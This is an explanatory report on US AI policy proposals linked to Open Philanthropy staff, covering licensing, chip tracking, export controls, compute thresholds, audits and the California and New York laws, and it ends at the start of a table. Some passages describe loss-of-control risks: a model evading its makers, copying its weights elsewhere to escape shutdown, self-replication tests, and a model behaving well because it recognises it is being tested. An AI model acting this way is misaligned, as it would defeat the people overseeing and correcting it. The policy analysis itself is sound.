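# Open Philanthropy staff views on which US AI policies would reduce catastrophic risk

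## Who are these funders, and how did they choose among AI governance options?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out where money and careers do the most good. Part of its AI budget goes to AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

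Two people who shaped Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance have published policy proposals. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grantmaking in this area, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy in April 2023. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive, published a paper on if-then commitments in September 2024. Such commitments are promises or rules that if a model has a given capability, certain protections must be in place, with a delay if they are not. Both wrote in their own names, and neither document is the organisation's position.

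### The two authors and their ties

Muehlhauser joined in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit concerned with AI risk, according to Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that in October 2023 he also held one of four board seats at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had invested in Anthropic, had argued for giving Muehlhauser a seat. Tallinn told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start, since a safety-minded company was also one more competitor.

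Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, five months before the paper on if-then commitments, to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. His *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) says he left because he no longer did much grantmaking, people were confused about his say over grants, and he was married to the president of a major AI company (Daniela Amodei of Anthropic). He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, so he published his 2026 revision of the if-then approach after going to work for a company that such commitments are meant to restrain.

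A reader of the 2024 announcement guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Karnofsky did not dispute that he had a serious conflict of interest. His wife had no plan to sell all her shares, which carry voting rights, and he said he could hardly claim to be impartial even if she did. He added that he would pause AI if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocates would either lower the value of those shares or not affect it.

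### What they are trying to prevent

Two kinds of catastrophe recur in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. One is misuse, where people deliberately use an advanced system to cause harm. The other is loss of control, where a powerful autonomous system does things its makers can't stop. The organisation thought either could happen soon, "e.g. in the next 15 years".

Open Philanthropy judges scale by whether AI would be transformative, meaning that it would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how clever the software is. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser gave the example of narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and set off an unintended war. He thought this unlikely, but it would count as transformative.

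A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers often define it by the compute, or computing power, used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers train these models on clusters, which are large groups of advanced chips linked to work on one model. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

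### Which goals are worth wanting?

Muehlhauser's 2020 post opens with a success from another field, in which foundation-funded research helped to produce a law. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors took their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter helped to draft the bill that followed. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

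Muehlhauser described the difficulty of choosing AI policies in terms of intermediate goals, such as "license large clusters", which are more specific than "reduce extreme AI risk" but broader than a single project. For many of these goals, he wrote, the organisation was unsure whether achieving them would be good or bad, as well as whether anyone could achieve them. Tighter rules in the US and Europe might reduce the risk, but they might also let states with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

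He called this "sign uncertainty", and it matters a lot to a funder. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 40% is really a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each. The grant is just as likely to have an effect, but each expected unit of benefit costs four times as much, so a funder with a high bar will turn it down.

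In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to offer because his expectations about them were still shifting. Open Philanthropy instead funded research on which goals would help, scholarships and career advice to build up the field, and training and advice for governments. It also funded a few aims that looked safe, such as better methods for checking that an AI system will behave as intended.

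By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours on candidate goals with other veterans of the field, and he reported very little consensus on which ones were even net positive. They didn't agree on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier. This made it hard to spend money well. Without settled goals, he couldn't easily hire others to pursue them, and few people shared his concern for the very long-run future, which made it hard to delegate the research that might settle them. He largely advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for an "AI crunch time", which he guessed would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 if it came before 2100.

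One reader was surprised to hear that several people had already tried to work out the goals, because that reader had seen almost none of the basic steps, such as writing down a range of plausible goals or running scenario exercises.

### The survey

Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities, which in October and November 2022 sent questions to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term perspective. Of these, 107 replied. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes the questions. Respondents gave their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good outcomes. They estimated the risk of existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive. They also said how they would feel about funding going to each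 of 53 intermediate goals, and suggested other goals.

The respondents were people who knew the field. Some may have been funders, but this was not a poll of funders. The wording also matters, because someone might support a licensing law but consider a grant to promote it wasteful if the law has no chance of passing or others are already funding the effort.

The announcement does not rank the 53 goals. Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the results to people who requested access, and expected them to follow its policy on sharing it. The survey's timing is also awkward, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later commented that events since the survey had changed the situation and opened "various policy windows", and warned that readers might notice "odd omissions". The team member still thought it was a good second-level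 introduction to the subject, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists.

Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas five months after the survey closed. In 2020 he had given a couple of examples of goals worth supporting but had no concrete list, so even a tentative list was a large step.

### What the funders said they wanted

Jaan Tallinn is another large donor in this field. He put his 2024 grants at $51 million in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose assessors use his published priorities as guidance when recommending grants but are free to depart from them.

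Tallinn's priorities have openly aimed to slow AI down, and have included liability laws, labelling requirements, certification of data centres, speed limits, committees with a veto, and a global off-switch. One critic told him in public that most of these were too complicated and too easy for companies to game, and that he would do better to fund local coalitions against new data centres. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update". Neither of them ranked the measures by importance in that exchange.

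Tallinn's grants show some of the same interests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee is a small group that seeks out projects instead of waiting for applications. In 2024 it put $900,000 of Tallinn's money into prototypes of "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would let a chip enforce limits on its own use. It also gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute, and $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that runs export controls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 came to $63.64 million, and that year the fund also offered a prize for work on inspections between frontier labs. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding several 2026 grants, so their giving is no longer entirely separate.

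Coefficient Giving's request for proposals reads quite differently. It invited applications in six subject areas:

- technical AI governance, such as tests of models, security for model weights and ways of governing compute
- policy development, meaning government policies in enough detail for policymakers to debate and carry out
- frontier company policy, including if-then commitments, incident reporting and outside audits
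- international AI governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis and threat modelling

The organisation did not rank these. They are also kinds of work, whereas Tallinn's items are measures he would like to see in force. An applicant could have won money under "law" for showing that some liability scheme was a bad idea. Coefficient Giving similarly said that research could include arguing that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise". On government policies, it only pointed to examples that "seem like they might be valuable" and typically needed more development and debate. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year.

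The request closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing that year, but it wanted staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves and less time sorting applications.

Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced on 9 July 2026 that Watney would take over US AI policy. Watney, who also took charge of a fund for economic growth, had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works to speed up science and industry. Muehlhauser helped to recruit him and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". That team may still make some US grants, though the hope is that Watney will eventually run the whole portfolio. Muehlhauser, who wrote the twelve ideas, no longer leads the grantmaking to which they most directly apply, so they are a poor guide to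 what the organisation will fund next.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It gives no separate total for policy.

### Too little advocacy, or too much influence?

These funders have been criticized from opposite sides. One group, advocates who tried to interest Congress in AI safety bills, complains that the money went to research and left nobody to promote the results. They estimate that the field has at least three researchers for every advocate, and say it has accumulated "orphaned" policies that no one has drafted as a bill or taken to an official. They also argue that drafting teaches things that reading does not. While writing model legislation, they learned that the National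 Institute of Standards and Technology, which might seem an obvious place for an AI safety office, is not a regulator and did not want the job.

The ratio comes from the advocates, who have an obvious stake in it. They also concede that most research money comes from charitable donations, which can pay for only a little direct political advocacy. Funders can also defend favouring research on the grounds that, if they can't tell whether a law would help, paying people to push for it may do harm, while a useless study mostly wastes money. That defence was stronger in 2020 than after April 2023, when Muehlhauser had a list of policies he was willing to publish.

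Still, the advocates have a point about emphasis, since the descriptions of five of the six subject areas in Coefficient Giving's request begin with "developing and vetting". Some donors go further and suspect the organisation of avoiding whole strategies. The author of *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote in the discussion below it that an Open Philanthropy grant was "weak to moderate evidence" that a group did not pursue certain approaches, but acknowledged that the funder had not explicitly ruled any out. Another participant pointed to Open Philanthropy's recent grant to Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to the public and to policymakers. Tallinn's grants to the Action Fund and the AI Policy Institute also count against a blanket charge against funders.

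Bordelon, writing in Politico, complained that the money had already bought too much influence. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that it had "effectively created in 2022". Each of the three senators closest to then majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023), which relayed the story, called the influence covert.

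The critics Bordelon quoted had different objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on issues where their funders have policy goals. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

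Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that it played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many groups that did not share its concerns. He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, pledged to put any returns into philanthropy. On licensing, Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies most and so favour smaller ones. Many of the experts in Bordelon's article disputed this. The replies are least convincing on how fellows were selected. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy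 said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Bordelon gives strong evidence that the network had access to Congress, but weaker evidence that it affected policy. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI, and the office would not say whether that person was working on the senator's licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI. People in the network also disagreed about licensing, the policy that critics thought the network was pushing for the companies' benefit. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, recommended it to Congress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners".

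## How would licensing, chip tracking and export controls reduce the risk?

Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that he was publishing *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* because many people had asked him for ideas, and that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone". He said that none of the ideas was original to him and that he might easily change his mind. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to implement it. He also warned that any of them might do more harm than good, even if he was right about the danger from AI.

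He thinks the US generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

His list is in no order of priority. In short form, the US would:

1. control exports of frontier models
2. require security features on cutting-edge chips
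3. track those chips and license big clusters
4. license the development of frontier models
5. require strong information security for frontier models
6. require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor
7. fund particular kinds of safety research
8. fund research on defensive information security
9. let companies work together on safety without breaking antitrust law
10. require reports of certain AI incidents
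11. clarify developers' liability for concrete harms
12. create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly

The first four policies and the last would determine who may have powerful chips and models, and who can turn them off. Chips are a convenient place to start because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones, whereas people can copy data, code and model weights almost for free.

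### What the five controls would require

Under the export controls, an American developer would need permission to send a frontier model's weights to anyone abroad, including allies. The aim is to keep the most dangerous models from spreading. A terrorist group or hostile state that gets the weights can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Muehlhauser also wanted some limits on API access, which lets customers query a model over the internet without holding its weights. A rival can collect enough answers through the API to train a smaller model that performs about as well.

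Chip tracking would apply to the companies that make, sell and own advanced chips. The government would record where the chips are and require a licence to link a large number of them. Muehlhauser suggested using the definition of an advanced chip from the October 2022 export controls. The policy is aimed at the risk that someone secretly trains a powerful model, maliciously or carelessly, and nobody outside the project knows until it is finished.

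A development licence applies to the model rather than the hardware, and would require a company to get permission before training a frontier model. Muehlhauser defended this mainly as a way for the government to see what models companies were building and to limit the spread of those models. It would also let an official refuse a training run before it starts. That matters most for loss of control, because a model could evade its makers while it is still inside the company.

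Manufacturers would be responsible for the chip features. A chip could help prove that its owner was obeying the export rules, or report on its activity without revealing trade secrets. It could limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which would make it much less useful for training a large model. It could also shut down on command. Manufacturers could add some of these features to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, but features built into the silicon are harder to tamper with.

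Data-centre operators might have to install a power cutoff that isn't connected to any network, so that they could quickly shut down a model doing something its makers can't otherwise stop. Muehlhauser believed that most data centres had no such switch, and he pointed to a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg and was made worse by the lack of one. Chips could also be used to shut a model down remotely, though a cyberattack could disable this method. Neither method would help much if the model had already copied its weights to machines elsewhere. A company could install a cutoff without waiting for a law if it was cheap enough.

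*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the institute that Muehlhauser used to run, goes much further. It recommends that the US build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities altogether and prepare for international agreements. It concludes that only one of the futures it considers, the one with an off switch and a halt, appears to avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

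### Why the rules need each other

If nobody tracks chips, a company could buy them through several resellers and secretly build a cluster to train a frontier model. It could then train the model without applying for a development licence, so no inspector would check its security and no auditor would test the model. Muehlhauser warned that companies could use undeclared compute to get around the other compute rules in this way. He also thought security requirements would be hard to apply without development licences, since the government has to know who is training a frontier model before it can require them to protect it.

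Chip tracking and export controls also depend on other measures. A register of chips relies on the honesty of the people who fill it in, unless the chips themselves can help confirm the entries. Export controls on models don't do much if a foreign buyer can get the chips and train an equivalent model.

So a government that adopts only one of these rules may get much less than a fifth of the benefit. The shortfall is smaller for the biggest projects, because a cluster that needs an enormous building and its own power supply is hard to hide. It is larger for modest clusters, which become more dangerous as training gets more efficient.

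### What does "$1 billion" of compute catch?

Licensing frontier models requires defining them. Muehlhauser suggested either a test of general capabilities or, more simply, a compute threshold, such as "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". It isn't obvious what this threshold means in practice.

Take the A100, a common training chip in 2023, with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Assume that a training run uses 40% of that speed and that a large customer rents each chip for $1.50 an hour:

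- Operations per chip-hour: 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17
- Operations per dollar: 4.5 × 10^17 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3 × 10^17
- Operations for $1 billion: 3 × 10^17 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^26

The answer depends heavily on the price of computing. At about $4 an hour, which a customer might have paid without a long contract, $1 billion buys only 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, which OpenAI had released a month before the post, are around 2 × 10^25. At that price, the $1 billion threshold would have been about five times higher than GPT-4's estimated total and would have applied only to its successors.

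Two years later, the threshold is still 3 × 10^26 operations, but companies can use a newer chip, the H100, with a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If it rents for $2 an hour and utilisation is the same, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations, and a run that reaches the threshold costs about $420 million instead of $1 billion. More companies can afford that, so the rule applies to more of them.

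Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. After two years, a developer can match the original $1 billion model with an eighth of the operations, or 3.75 × 10^25, which is well below the threshold and costs about $53 million. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering large models that are no longer remarkable and missing small ones that are as capable as those it was written for.

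Regulators could keep adjusting the compute threshold, but lowering it as algorithms become more efficient would bring in many small developers, and raising it as frontier models use more compute would exempt models as dangerous as those it once covered. Testing capabilities directly would be more accurate, but that can't be done before a model is trained, so a licence to begin training has to rely on compute or on a forecast of capabilities.

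### What Muehlhauser left out

Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that he left export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of his proposals because the US already had them. He saw advantages and disadvantages to these controls, but thought they might be a necessary complement to his proposals because the equipment controls help preserve a single supply chain in which later chip rules could work. He warned that officials who understood the technology would have to keep the controls up to date.

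Politics proved as much of a problem as technology. In summer 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World (2025) described an "abrupt change" and a breakdown of the consensus that national security came before sales. As recently as March 2025, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware.

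By 2023 Muehlhauser weakly expected subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research to do net harm, partly because they probably bring transformative AI closer. A year earlier he had weakly favoured them. He thought high-skill immigration might be an exception, since it moves talent around instead of creating it, but he wasn't sure. He guessed that a national research cloud, which would give more researchers access to compute, was unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and increase the number of people who could train a dangerous model.

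He thought the world needed global regulation, but he hadn't seen a proposal for a new treaty or institution that looked both feasible and effective. He preferred that the US act first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with the 2022 chip controls.

The remaining omission was regulation that only slows AI down, such as a law that denied developers the "fair use" defence when they train on copyrighted text. Muehlhauser thought some laws like this might be good because they would give people more time. But he cared less about slowing AI in 2023 than about being able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later. A register of clusters and a working off switch help much more with that than a copyright ruling does.

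The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, gives a reason to agree with him: extra time is more valuable late in the process, when the risk of rushing is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. A constant cap on the share of compute that companies use for research gains most of its extra time too early. The group also thinks the US could order a slowdown immediately with almost no preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. This weakens, but doesn't remove, the case for building elaborate controls first.

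The Institute for Progress, the think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded, likewise supports some preparation but is much more hesitant about using it. It points out that researchers understand little about how much automated AI research would speed things up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, no longer thought preparation was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow down now because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. His argument is largely consistent with Muehlhauser's principle. If Amodei is right, the US has entered the dangerous period without most of the tools on the 2023 list.

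### Surveillance and evasion

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* and attacked much of it. He could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones need regulatory consent and that this hasn't held up progress much. He reserved judgement on the licences because he couldn't tell how strict they would be or who would decide. But he thought the chip features would amount to "a complete surveillance society" for computers, and predicted that they would drive a lot of activity underground. He also asked whether he would still be able to bring in a computer from Mexico.

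He probably would, since the proposal concerns cutting-edge chips and not ordinary laptops. His worry about surveillance is better founded. A government that can switch off a chip in an emergency could also switch it off in a trade dispute, and foreign customers know this. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and shouldn't have them.

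Congress has considered a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. The bill would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips exported from the US, and sellers would have to report chips that were not where they should be. As introduced, it left any further security features to a later study. The bill would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't provide a way to find out what chips in the US were computing.

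Some ways of checking compliance don't require building anything into the chip. The AI Futures Project suggests giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee so they can see how a company uses its compute. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. These methods are less intrusive for the public than Cowen feared, but they work only on companies the government already knows about.

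Cowen also complained that Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations while letting government subsidies for AI off "scot-free". Muehlhauser partly addressed this in a footnote, where he said he had come to doubt new subsidies. But he didn't propose cutting existing ones, which might have been simpler than licensing clusters.

### Open models and the 2025 export rule

Cowen also asked whether Muehlhauser wanted to ban all open-source AI, which the post doesn't mention. But publishing a model's weights online makes them available in every country, so a strict export control would in effect forbid open release above the threshold. It wouldn't affect smaller open models, and it couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model as good as the restricted ones.

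The Biden administration tried a version of this policy in January 2025. The Commerce Department's "AI diffusion" rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the US and certain allied countries. It also exempted models whose weights anyone could download, which avoided a fight over open publication but let developers escape the control by publishing their weights.

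The rule didn't last long enough for anyone to tell whether it worked. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it put in a second tier.

### Reporting without permission

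President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to the chip and model registers. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second.

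On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations cost about $330 million in 2023, a third of the figure in Muehlhauser's example. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size could do this in under ten months without appearing on the register, though its owner would still have to report the model.

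The order gave the government information but no power to refuse permission, so it was tracking without licensing. It was also easy to undo. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no law kept the reporting requirement in place.

### Power to block, and who would hold it

Licensing gives officials discretion, and they may use it badly. Deborah Raji and Jack Clark had already worried, for different reasons, about which companies licensing would favour. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* requires, among other tests, that an intervention not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

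The government itself could misuse licensing powers. In March 2026, after Anthropic tried to limit military use of its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the White House banned the military from using them. An administration that could also withhold a training licence would have had much more leverage over the company. The AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, rules based on expert judgements of each company's risk, but admits that a malicious government could abuse them more easily than a compute limit that applies to everyone. A fixed threshold, however, is not very accurate, as the $1 billion example shows.

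Support for blocking powers has nevertheless grown, including within the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government the power to stop or discourage the release of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a more general pacing of the frontier.

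The important change from June is that government testers or licensed third parties could block internal training runs as well as releases under the November plan, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Capability thresholds would also stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not kept up. This is close to Muehlhauser's development licence, though it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker testing scheme, in which a government office must evaluate each model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if the office misses its deadline.

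Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He recommends a speed limit under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure. The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month wait.

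AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help to shape rules for its own market. But the plan leaves small competitors alone, and Anthropic has already accepted some of the burden by putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". That would leave states free to impose stricter rules in most areas, which a company seeking one convenient national rule would be unlikely to ask for.

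The plan is still an outline. Stanton (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that American AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may well oppose it.

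## What would security rules, audits, incident reports and liability add?

Muehlhauser's other seven ideas, numbers 5 to 11 on his list, mostly concern how careful companies are while building frontier models and whether outsiders find out when they are careless. These ideas are less drastic than licences and off switches, and legislators have accepted them more readily. California and New York have passed weak versions of some.

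### Keeping thieves away from the weights

The fifth idea is to make frontier developers meet extra-strict security standards for their networks, buildings and staff. Muehlhauser wanted these to apply during training too, since an unfinished model can be worth stealing.

Most safeguards on a commercial model work only while the company is running it. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and closes the accounts of suspicious customers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters or account checks, and can remove the refusals with fairly little further training. One theft could therefore undo much of the benefit of a government's other rules, even if those rules were all sound.

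Ordinary security precautions may stop a criminal gang from stealing model weights, but an intelligence service is much harder to keep out, and security strict enough to do it would slow down researchers who need the weights every day. A company that accepts this burden alone may fall behind careless rivals, which is a good reason for a rule that binds them all. But even perfect security against thieves wouldn't stop a company from losing control of its own model. Karnofsky later came to doubt that protecting weights deserved such a high priority.

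Under the eighth idea, the government would fund research on defensive security, which could make strict protection cheaper. Muehlhauser thought even the broadest funding would help, though it could also target the systems that companies use to build and run frontier models. But a grant can't make a company adopt what researchers invent, and the results may come years after the models that needed them.

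### Safety research that makes things worse

Muehlhauser was much more cautious about the seventh idea, funding specific kinds of research on alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation (measuring what they can do). He warned that if the government doesn't specify the research well enough, the money can "effectively widen (rather than shrink) the gap" between AI's capabilities and the methods for making it safe.

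This can happen because research that makes a model more obedient often makes it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. The method grew partly out of alignment research, and it helped turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT. A fund open to anything called alignment would attract a lot of work like this, much of which companies would have paid for anyway. If such a fund brings capabilities forward by two years and safety methods by only one, safety falls another year behind capabilities.

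Security research has less of this problem, because making a data centre more secure doesn't make the models in it more capable. Being specific about alignment also has a drawback, because officials would have to choose the right topics when experts disagree about them. If they chose badly, a narrow programme would waste its money.

### What can an auditor find out?

The sixth idea is to require safety tests, some of them run by independent auditors who meet certain criteria. Muehlhauser's example came from the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without help, and found them ineffective at doing so. But the testers couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had access to the version OpenAI released.

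An auditor can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because someone with more time or better tools might succeed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave unusually well. Auditors can assess the company's conduct more reliably, by checking whether staff ran the tests they promised and who can access the weights. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, so a lot depends on the criteria auditors must meet, which Muehlhauser left open.

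An audit just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, has testified to Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them. An auditor who could see only the finished product would miss this.

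*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 98% of the experts who answered a survey agreed at least somewhat that leading AI companies should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, opened the survey nine days after Muehlhauser's post. It invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what these companies should do, and 51 replied.

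The survey is good evidence of what a selected group believed in the spring of 2023, but not that audits reduce risk. The organisers chose people for their expertise and availability, and respondents took a median of 11 minutes to answer. They tended to agree with almost everything, and support for the practices averaged 85.2%. *New Survey*, the summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists both Muehlhauser and Karnofsky among the participants, so the result isn't an independent check on Muehlhauser's list. The statements were also about what companies should do, not what the law should require of them. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.8 for audits and 0.9 for notifying the government before deployment.

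### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is much milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, SB 1047 would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing.

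Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover topics set by the state, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights, but the company decides what to promise on each. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to use any. Every three months or so, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

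SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Muehlhauser's list has nothing like this, and these protections may be one of the more useful parts of the law, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is following its framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and release reports as identical. The New York incident deadline and penalties below come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which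 describes the law as first enacted.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
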